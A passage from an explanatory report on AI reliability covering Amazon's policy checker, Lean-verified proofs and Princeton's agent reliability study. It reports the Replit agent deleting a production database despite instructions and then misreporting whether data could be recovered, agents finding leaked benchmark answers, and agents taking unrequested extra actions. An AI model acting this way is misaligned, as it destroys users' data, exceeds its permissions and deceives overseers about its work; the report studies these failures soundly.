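Nobody outside the company can repeat the main test, because the altered examples are not public, and no independent benchmark seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest is *The cure?* (2025), a small trial by tecRacer, a consultancy that works with AWS products. The trial used a fictional insurer that covers attacks by mythical creatures, and ran the same few questions twice. ARc correctly approved the answer that a basic policy does not cover 51 zombies in the first run but found it ambiguous in the second. The printed question has "hold" in one run and "held" in the other, so the cause could be chance or the one-letter change in wording. The second result was the more cautious one, and none of the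 printed results is a wrong approval. The trial also found that ARc often could not translate vague wording.

AWS has since begun checking actions as well as answers. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a service, still in preview, that blocks an AI agent's action if it violates a rule that people have approved. Delta Air Lines plans to use it. A request to pay €200 to a certain booking is already structured data, so checking it should avoid much of the translation that causes ARc's errors. The rules still have to be right, and according to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, AWS's Shawn Bice acknowledged that a proof holds only for the rules and the system the customer has specified.

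### Is ARc experimental?

ARc has been on general sale for more than a year, and An and colleagues cite users in education, finance and logistics. Of the neural-symbolic language systems discussed so far, it is the clearest example of one used outside research.

The checker is still experimental in the sense that no one has established an upper limit on how often it fails. The solver's step comes with a proof, but the translations before it have only an error rate measured in one private test with mostly artificial mistakes. An airline would have to measure the rate again for its own policy and passengers' questions.

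If an airline accepted the remaining risk, it could send out the answers the checker approved without having staff review them. But in Amazon's own trial, more than half of the answers were still unapproved after vetting and three rounds of revision, and those would need a staff review or some other check.

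## Machine-checked mathematical proofs

Amazon's policy checker has an exact solver but depends on LLMs to translate every answer for it. In mathematics, neural models can now write their whole argument in the formal proof language Lean, and a program can then check every step. In 2026, their proofs settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. These systems are the strongest counterexample to the view that the neural-symbolic approach remains experimental.

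### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker. Its users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems. Suppose a model has to prove that 4 + 10 is even, and the library contains the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. The model writes the statement in Lean, followed by a short proof that cites the theorem.
2. Lean expands this into a fully explicit proof. The theorem works like a function with two inputs, a proof that the first number is even and a proof that the second one is. Its output is a proof that their sum is even.
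3. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that each input proves exactly what the theorem requires. Here 4 = 2 × 2 and 10 = 2 × 5, so both do. If the model had supplied a proof that 10 is divisible by 5, the kernel would have rejected it.
4. Lean can list every axiom on which the finished proof depends. If the model skipped a step with the placeholder "sorry", or simply assumed the result, the list reveals it.

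The parts of Lean that expand short proofs and search for missing steps are large and may contain bugs. The kernel checks whatever those parts produce, so only a bug in the kernel could let a false proof pass.

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar discovered that a malicious program could make Lean's kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one, according to *The Lean Language Reference* (2026). The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report, and *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* attributes the fault to the implementation rather than to Lean's logic.

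Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in other languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. One version, nanoda, did not have the July bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Cross-checking therefore protects better against accidents than against deliberate cheating.

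### Why an unreliable model can produce a reliable proof

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The hard part is picking it out from nearly 300 failures. If p is the chance that an attempt is correct, and a checker accepts every correct attempt and a fraction f of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are correct is

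p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

| Wrong answers accepted (f) | Accepted answers that are correct if p = 1% | Accepted answers that are correct if p = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 9% | 98.9% |

A fairly good checker is enough for a model that is usually right, but not for one that is usually wrong. If a model is right 1% of the time and its checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, about half of the accepted answers will be wrong. Amazon's checker accepted 1.8% of wrong answers in its main test. Lean's false-acceptance rate is so close to zero that even if a model fails thousands of times on a problem, the one proof Lean accepts is still trustworthy.

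### From Olympiad problems to open ones

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used the checker to train the model as well. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) describes how AlphaProof's developers converted about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean. They then trained a network on these statements by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the board-game program AlphaZero. The network attempts a proof, Lean accepts or rejects it without human grading, and training makes the successful steps more likely. On a hard problem, AlphaProof first generates and learns from millions of similar problems.

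At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and the geometry program AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. Only five of the 609 human contestants solved the hardest of the four. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand. AlphaProof was slow, partly because it had to prove for itself any known theorem that Lean's library lacked. A year later Google's Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model, solved five of the six new problems in ordinary language.

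The models of 2026 combine the two approaches by finding an argument in ordinary mathematical language and then translating it into Lean. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, says this translation was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. He was discussing a proof that OpenAI had published the day before, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The proof, which came with a Lean version, shows that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time.

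In October, OpenAI's models proved Christopher Sogge's 1991 local smoothing conjecture, which limits how long waves can stay sharply focused. According to РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*, the model generated the final proof on October 18, and a Lean version was ready the next day. The result holds in every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which mathematicians had confirmed in three dimensions only in 2025. OpenAI released the proof and the Lean version on October 26 with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

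On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude in about six weeks. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read, and Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

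The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later. They ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally verified never to accept an incorrect proof, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains. One of those two checked the proof in just over three minutes.

Four days after Alpöge's release, OpenAI settled how quickly a computer can calculate the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about n log n operations for n values. Markus Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, describes a paper that contains both a faster method and a limit on how fast any method can be. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* that circuits that only add values and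 multiply them by constants can do it in about n√(log n) operations, and cannot do it in fewer. Maier says this result also has a machine-checked Lean proof.

These systems have plainly been used beyond benchmarks, since no benchmark contained the answers. A person does not have to check each proof. Nobody can bound how often a model will fail to find a proof, but such failures are obvious. Once several independent checkers have accepted a proof, there is hardly any doubt that the formal statement is true.

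### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The remaining weak point is that the formal statement may not mean what people think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is a whole number greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version that leaves out "positive" is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A model could disprove that version in one line and seem to have disproved the theorem itself.

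*AI4SLT* (2026), a project that formalized part of statistical learning theory in Lean, documents three misstatements that remained after repeated review by AI. One used the area of a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve. That can work if the curve only rises or only falls, but not in general. For example, the curve x(1 − x) has height 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so a rectangle of either height has no area, but the area under the curve between those points is 1/6.

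The model could not prove the three statements because they were all false. It kept leaving gaps and proposing larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples. *AI4SLT* therefore recommends treating a gap that persists as a reason to recheck the statement.

There is no such warning when a statement is true but differs from the intended one. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 from a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, and Lean accepted the proof. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard first asked for someone to confirm that the statement was correct.

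Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website, replied that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which appeared in two obscure problem collections from 1997. The harder one, from a 1996 paper, apparently remained unsolved. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem in 1997, in which case Aristotle correctly proved a statement that Erdős did not intend.

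Major results can have smaller gaps of the same kind. On the day of the Fourier result, OpenAI also published a proof that the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n to the power 9/4. The paper's theorem allows the calculation to use division, but *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) points out that the Lean version covers only calculations without it. Mathematicians have long known ways of removing division from such calculations, so the gap is probably minor, but a reader told only that the proof was "verified in Lean" would not know about it.

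The same paper contains a result that OpenAI did not announce, a lower bound on the size of circuits that detect repeated items in a list. Researchers had sought a bound this strong since the early 1970s. Ryan Williams and Or Zamir noticed the result while reading the paper, and the Lean files do not fully cover it, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

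Checking statements is far less work than checking proofs. When OpenAI released ten earlier results, its index listed twelve formal statements. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, contrasts these with 249 pages of mathematics. A reader also has to check the definitions that the statements use.

For *M2F* (2026), a system that converts textbooks and papers into Lean, a human expert compared every statement used in the main proof tests with its source. AI reviewers could help sort the cases but not approve them, because they may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the statements. AI can still help find faults. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) prompts an AI auditor to look for suspiciously simple proofs or disproofs, a search that would catch the Fermat mistake at once.

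The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was better protected because it was older than the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on Mathlib, so nobody could have worded it to suit Claude's argument. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the proof was of this statement and used only Lean's three standard axioms. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that he also tested whether the formal statement implied other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A faulty definition would probably have made at least one of those implications fail.

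### Do other fields meet the same conditions?

Mathematics has four advantages that few other fields combine:

| Condition | Mathematics | Law | Medicine | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared formal definitions | For much of the subject | Rare, since courts interpret words such as "reasonable" | For drugs and diagnoses, less so for what patients describe | A company can write its own |
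| Exact success | Yes | For some deadlines and tax sums | For some dose limits | For refund sums and valid itineraries |
| Free retries | Yes | While drafting | While planning treatment | For a few seconds before replying |
| Harmless failures | Yes | Only before filing | Only before treatment | Only before replying, and no reply also has a cost |

Even in mathematics, libraries of formal definitions are incomplete. Meta's *Advancing Science Together* (2026) describes ATLAS, an open library with more than 45,000 computer-checked definitions and results from 26 textbooks. But in late 2025, Buzzard noted that the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, could not yet be stated in Mathlib because the library lacked definitions of the two quantities that the conjecture equates.

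OpenAI's large release of October 6 shows why it helps when a system can retry and its failures are harmless. Its model tried about 4,000 problems, and the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. The many failed attempts wasted only computing time. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, all from a group without Lean proofs. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the company's mathematical advisory panel has since recommended publishing Lean proofs with such results.

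An exact test of success matters most, because retries help little without one. An airline could cheaply have a model draft 300 replies to one email, but if most were wrong, an ordinary checker could not reliably pick out a good one.

In law and medicine, exact checks cover only part of a decision. A program can confirm that a tax calculation follows the formula, but not that a court will class the payment as income. It can confirm that a dose is below the limit for a patient's recorded weight, but not that the nurse recorded the weight correctly. Marra and colleagues make the same point about programs that block an AI agent's unsafe actions, noting that the programs' guarantees depend on assumptions about what the agent perceives.

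The method suits some customer service tasks well. To rebook a passenger, a model could propose a hundred itineraries. Before the passenger saw them, a program could reject any with a full flight or too little time to change planes. The assistant would still have to ask her whether she would rather arrive early or avoid a second connection, because the program could not determine that.

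## Agents that run the same task many times

Unlike a program searching for a mathematical proof, an assistant that changes airline bookings can rarely retry a task without consequences, because each run may alter a real passenger's account. Before an airline lets an assistant make such changes, it needs to know whether the assistant would succeed again on a request it has handled correctly once.

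In an agent, an ordinary program called the scaffold gives an LLM a request and a list of tools, such as one that looks up a booking and one that issues a refund. The LLM outputs the name of a tool and its inputs, the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the LLM uses that text to generate the next step. This repeats until the LLM outputs that the task is finished. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

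Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The group, based at Princeton University, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields and divided reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs of a task have the same result, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
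- Robustness: whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence indicates when it is right.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are.

### The two benchmarks

GAIA consists of questions that are simple for people but require several steps, such as browsing the web, reading a spreadsheet and running a calculation. The team used 165 of them, at three levels of difficulty. The agent's short answer must match the official one.

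τ-bench simulates customer service. A program plays a customer with a name, a history and a goal, and the agent can read and change a database while following a written policy. It succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as it should. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team kept the remaining 26.

The team ran each task repeatedly under identical conditions, then with reworded instructions, faulty tools and altered data formats. It set the models' randomness to zero where it could, but the results still varied. One reason is that a busy server may add numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences can change which token comes next.

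The paper describes five runs per task, but the published τ-bench scores fit three, because every accuracy figure corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 78 (3 runs × 26 tasks). With only 26 tasks, each one accounts for almost four percentage points, so small differences between agents mean little.

For the final version, the team also audited the GAIA scaffold. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes three ways the team found for agents to reach the official answers: a file in the working directory contained them, the names of other folders revealed which benchmark it was, and some agents went straight to copies online. The team cleaned the file and the folder names and blocked the common websites. It also fixed a fault that had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. The leaks would have raised scores and the fault lowered them, so figures from earlier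 versions are not comparable with the final ones.

### Success in every run and in any run

If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that it completes in 80% of runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. So does a task that it completes in 20% of runs, because consistent failure counts as consistency. In one of the paper's examples, an airline agent approves the same refund in three of five attempts and refuses it in the other two, which would score only 0.04.

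The two airline assistants from the first section show what this measure captures beyond accuracy. Assistant A always fails on pet questions and always succeeds on the rest, while Assistant B has a 90% chance of succeeding on each question.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 90 | 90 |
| Questions right in at least one of eight runs (%) | 90 | Almost 100 |
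| Questions right in all eight runs (%) | 90 | 43 |
| Outcome consistency, given many runs | 1 | 0.64 |

The 43% is 0.9 to the eighth power. Proof search needs only one run to succeed, but for an airline that gets the same kind of request from eight passengers, success in every run matters more.

Four readers reported a mistake in the preprint's formula for consistency. The formula divided the variance of the results by p(1 − p), the largest variance possible at success rate p, and subtracted the result from 1. But it used the sample variance, which estimates the variance of a larger population and for five runs equals 1.25 times p(1 − p). Every task with mixed results therefore scored 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the program rounded up to 0, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same consistency score as one that succeeded three times.

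The final version divides the plain variance, p(1 − p), by 0.25, its largest possible value. The score is therefore 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². The old divisor was meant to remove the influence of accuracy, and the new one doesn't, so an agent that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong gets a high score. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the weakest agent, with 12.9% accuracy, has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as the best agents.

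GPT-5.5 scored 0.83 on τ-bench, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. That score would fit 21 tasks ending the same way in all three runs and five ending differently across runs. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.60 on GAIA, so two runs of the same task ended differently at least a quarter of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues also compared the steps that agents took. One score compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, and another is based on how many insertions, deletions or replacements would turn one sequence of steps into the other. Agents repeated the types of action more consistently than their order. On GAIA, for example, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 for types and 0.61 for order. An auditor who has to check thousands of refunds might care about the order, even though a passenger who gets the right refund will not. Agents' use of resources also varied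 between runs. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for consistent resource use on GAIA, which corresponds to a typical variation of about half the average.

### Faulty tools and reworded requests

The robustness score is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 when tools failed, so this measure now barely distinguishes between them.

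The test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. It introduced a fault, such as a timeout, into that share of tool calls, but in the paper's pseudocode the test program itself then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. Only 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would get past these retries, which is about 2% of all calls. An agent that made ten calls would have a 19% chance of seeing any error. The high scores show that agents can deal with an occasional failure, but not that they could work through an outage of the booking system.

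Models still differ in how well they handle reworded tasks, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96 in the tracker. GPT-4o rewrote each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. Earlier tests did the same to single questions, but an agent that misreads a request can then act on the mistake. Rewording hurt several agents more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because an airline's database permits only a few sensible actions, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to an entirely different web search.

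The rewording sometimes changed how much reasoning a question required. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names France and Paris, which removes most of the reasoning. Such changes could make the agents seem less sensitive to wording than they are.

### Knowing when it will fail

After each task, the team asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether these numbers match actual success rates. If an agent is well calibrated, tasks with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

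An agent's confidence reports can be well calibrated without distinguishing the tasks it will complete from those it will fail. If it completes 80 of 100 tasks and reports 80% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports can't help an airline decide which 20 tasks to give to staff.

Google's models have moved in this direction on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, calibration rose from 0.63 to 0.79 while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, calibration rose from 0.71 to 0.79 and discrimination fell slightly, from 0.75 to 0.72. The trend is not universal. On τ-bench, discrimination rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5, but Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 0.52.

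The overall predictability score combines both qualities. It is the Brier score subtracted from 1:

1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence as a fraction, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This score also depends heavily on accuracy. Suppose an agent always reports 90% confidence. Each success costs it (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure 0.9² = 0.81, so with accuracy a, it scores 0.19 + 0.8a. The table compares this imaginary agent with real ones on τ-bench, using Google's page, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the GPT-5.5 page.

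| Model | Accuracy (%) | Predictability | An agent of equal accuracy that always reports 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The match is close enough that most of the progress on τ-bench could have come from agents becoming more accurate while staying as confident as before. The evidence of a real change is better on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 had a predictability of 0.80 with 62.8% accuracy, while the imaginary agent would have scored 0.69.

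An airline therefore could not rely on having its agent abstain when confidence is low. Rabanser and colleagues found that abstaining helped on τ-bench only with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, and only modestly. The confidence scores are also the agents' own reports. An objection posted on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, was that wording the question differently might produce different scores. The team replies in the final version that people who rent a closed model usually have no practical alternative to self-reported confidence.

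### Severity and the Replit database

For safety, GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for broken rules. On τ-bench, these covered unauthorized changes to bookings, wrong amounts of money, skipped identity checks and exceptions to policy. Each run with a violation got the weight of its worst one, 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high severity. The safety score is

1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those runs)

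Rabanser and colleagues average the other three dimensions into one reliability score but leave safety out because an average can hide a rare disaster. If an agent behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1%, good scores on the other dimensions would make it look acceptable. They want organizations to treat safety as a separate requirement.

The standard example is from 2025, when Replit's agent, which writes and runs software for users, deleted a production database (the live data of a working service) despite instructions not to. The Working Prototype's *Build for reliability* recounts that the agent then gave false information about whether the data could be recovered. A test that only counted failures would have given the deletion the same weight as a misnamed file.

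Keeping safety separate solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. An agent that deleted a database once in 1,000 runs and otherwise obeyed every rule would score 1 − 0.001 × 1 = 0.999, the same as an agent that made one minor slip every 250 runs. A test of 78 runs would have only a 7.5% chance of including the deletion.

The paper argues that tests of severity and rewording could have exposed the weakness in Replit's agent before release. This is plausible, particularly if testers had tried many phrasings of the instruction not to delete anything. But nobody ran these tests on that agent, and the severity score counts only violations during a test.

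Newer models break fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds are the most common violations that remain. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of runs, compared with 64.1% for Claude 3 Haiku. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's violations had an average severity of 0.6, which is possible only if at least one was in the highest category. GPT-4o, the judge, may have been too strict or too lenient, and the review on PREreview objects that nobody has fully established how reliable it is.

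### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues' main conclusion is that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Yet the tracker's six most reliable agents are also its six most accurate. Across all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and reliability is 0.92, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. On GAIA alone, it is 0.76.

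Part of this agreement is built into the formulas. Once an agent succeeds more often than not, further gains in accuracy tend to raise its outcome consistency, and they raise predictability even if its confidence never changes. A comparison of two OpenAI models on τ-bench shows the effect:

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 60.3 | 79.5 |
| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
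| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Nearly two-thirds of the gain in overall reliability came from predictability, and the imaginary agent that always reports 90% would have gained just as much.

Comparing 19 points of accuracy with eight points of reliability is also misleading, because the low ends of the two scales differ. An agent that fails every task has an accuracy of 0, but no agent in the tracker has a reliability below 0.69. Suppose an agent had a 50% chance of completing any task, always reported 50% confidence and was unaffected by faults or rewording. Over five runs per task, its outcome consistency would average 0.2. If its steps and costs varied about as much as other agents', its overall reliability would be roughly 0.77, near the middle of the table.

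Reliability improved almost as much as accuracy when each is measured by how far it falls short of a perfect score. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the error rate on τ-bench fell from 39.7% to 20.5%, a reduction of 48%, while the shortfall in reliability fell by about 41%.

The GAIA results support the original conclusion better. The tracker reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate there than their predecessors but no more reliable. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it a reliability of 0.79 on GAIA, while another agent with 25.7% accuracy has 0.82. A large gain in accuracy therefore need not raise the reliability score, though the less accurate agent is hardly the better choice. Reliability also varies among agents with similar accuracy. Three agents that complete between 49% and 53% of tasks across the two benchmarks have scores of 0.73, 0.77 and 0.80.

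There is good evidence that accuracy alone is not enough to describe an agent, but only weak evidence that reliability is generally improving more slowly than accuracy. In *New Paper*, their article for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the choice of measures is partly subjective and that reliability may still be improving fast, even if accuracy is improving faster. They also consider whether very high accuracy would make the issue irrelevant, and think that high-stakes autonomous work would require accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%.

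The reviewer on PREreview strongly recommended the paper but objected to weighting the dimensions equally. A bank, for example, should care more about a wrong payment than about an unpredictable computing bill. The reviewer also asked whether related measures count the same quality twice. The formulas for consistency and predictability suggest that they partly do.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say their reliability scores are not such a probability, because nobody has yet agreed on what counts as a failure for an agent or which requests to expect. Agents are widely used, but they remain experimental in the sense that no one has established an upper limit on how often they fail. How much this matters depends on whether someone checks the output before it takes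 effect. An agent that fails 10% of the time can help a programmer who reviews its code, but the same failure rate could be unacceptable if the agent issued refunds unsupervised.

### Newer models

As of late November 2026, the tracker had no results for models released after May, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra's spreadsheet score, mentioned in the first section, counts only questions the model answers correctly in every run. Without a success rate for single attempts, readers can't tell whether the model misses questions because they are too hard or because it answers them inconsistently.

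GPT-5.6 came between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6. *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting*, a study by Toloka, which sells AI data and evaluations, found that upgrading to GPT-5.6 worsened results on Toloka's set of business workflows. Eleven other upgrades within model families all improved results. Toloka reviewed the 153 workflows with the largest changes. In two-thirds of those that got worse, the agent had done something extra, such as opening a duplicate ticket, or had written a wrong value. It rarely failed to find the information it needed. Toloka could not rule out that unannounced changes to how OpenAI ran the models caused some of the difference.

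An airline agent with this fault might find the right booking, issue the correct refund and then issue it again. A test that checked only whether the passenger had received a refund would count this run as a success, but τ-bench compares the whole database, so it would catch the second payment.

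## How much testing a failure rate requires

A few dozen repeated tasks can show that an agent is inconsistent, but not that its failures are rare. Suppose an airline will let an assistant answer refund questions without staff review if it gives a harmful wrong answer less than once in 10,000 requests. A harmful answer either costs a passenger money she is owed or promises money the airline does not owe. At 1,000 refund questions a day, an assistant exactly at the limit would give a harmful answer every ten days on average.

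### Counting clean tests

If the assistant fails on a share p of requests, its chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At one failure in 10,000, it would pass 1,000 tests about 90% of the time, so a clean run of that length proves very little. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit, the airline needs so many tests that an assistant at the limit would pass them all only 5% of the time:

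(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Statisticians usually state the result in terms of n, as the 3/n rule. After n tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. If any test fails, more tests are required.

| Claimed failure rate | Tests if none fails | Tests if one fails | Tests if two fail |
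|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

If one of 30,000 tests fails, the best estimate of the failure rate is one in 30,000, but the upper limit rises from 1 to about 1.6 in 10,000, so the assistant misses its target. The airline can't keep adding tests until the result is good enough. If it extended the test to 47,000 whenever exactly one of the first 30,000 failed, an assistant with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%.

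Even a good assistant can easily fail a test that allows no failures. An assistant that fails on average once in 30,000 requests has a third of the failure rate the airline allows, but it would get through 30,000 tests without a failure only 37% of the time.

Amazon's policy checker, ARc, shows how little a short clean run establishes. After people had vetted its version of Ryanair's refund policy, it approved none of the 18 test answers that it should have turned down. Solving (1 − p)¹⁸ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 15%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 17%, because it is less exact for small n.)

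That 15% is a share of the wrong answers, not of all requests. If the chatbot being checked were wrong 10% of the time, up to 1.5% of all requests could end in a wrong approval, which is 150 times the airline's limit. To meet the limit, the checker could approve at most one wrong answer in 1,000, and establishing that would require testing it on about 3,000 wrong answers. Someone would have to judge about 30,000 of the chatbot's answers to find that many mistakes, so the smaller test would not save work.

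### What the rule assumes

The calculation is simple because it makes five assumptions, and a language system strains all of them.

The tests must come from the operational profile, the mix of requests that passengers will send. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Suppose the assistant fails on one in 100 questions about group bookings and on nothing else. If these questions make up 0.5% of requests in March, it fails 0.5 times in 10,000 and meets the target. If they reach 3% in August, it fails three times in 10,000. Seegmiller and Preum found that real prompts shift with time, user group and place, so a clean test result is valid only for a limited time.

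The tests must also be independent. An airline might be tempted to take 300 real questions and have an LLM reword each of them 100 times. But if the assistant misunderstands the rule behind a question, it will probably fail on many of the versions together. With m versions of each question and a correlation of ρ between their results, n tests are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 30,000 tests are worth about 600, enough to support a claim of one failure in 200. Three runs of each of 26 agent tasks are not 78 independent tests either.

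Then somebody has to judge every answer correctly. At five minutes each, 30,000 answers would take 2,500 hours of staff time, so the airline would probably use an LLM for most of them. If the LLM wrongly flagged just 1% of good answers, staff would still have 300 to review. Missed errors are worse, because more tests will not reveal a mistake that the LLM would always make too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that LLM judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake.

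The system must stay the same during and after the test. Any new instruction, policy document or model version could change answers that used to be right. An airline that rents a model may not control when the model changes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of LLM judges, acknowledges that changes to proprietary models make exact replication harder. Repairs are also changes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that testing can give confidence in a fix only if the program runs for a long time without a failure. Strictly, the count starts again from zero after each repair. The old questions are useful for checking that the repair worked, but the new count needs fresh ones because the developers have seen the old ones.

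Finally, a failure rate measured on random tests holds only if nobody is searching for inputs that fail. If one phrasing in a million makes the assistant promise a refund to anyone, 30,000 random tests have a 3% chance of including it. Someone who wants a refund they aren't owed can try variations for days and post the one that works. Once others copy it, that phrasing will appear more often than once in a million inputs.

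### Why testing cannot reach very low rates

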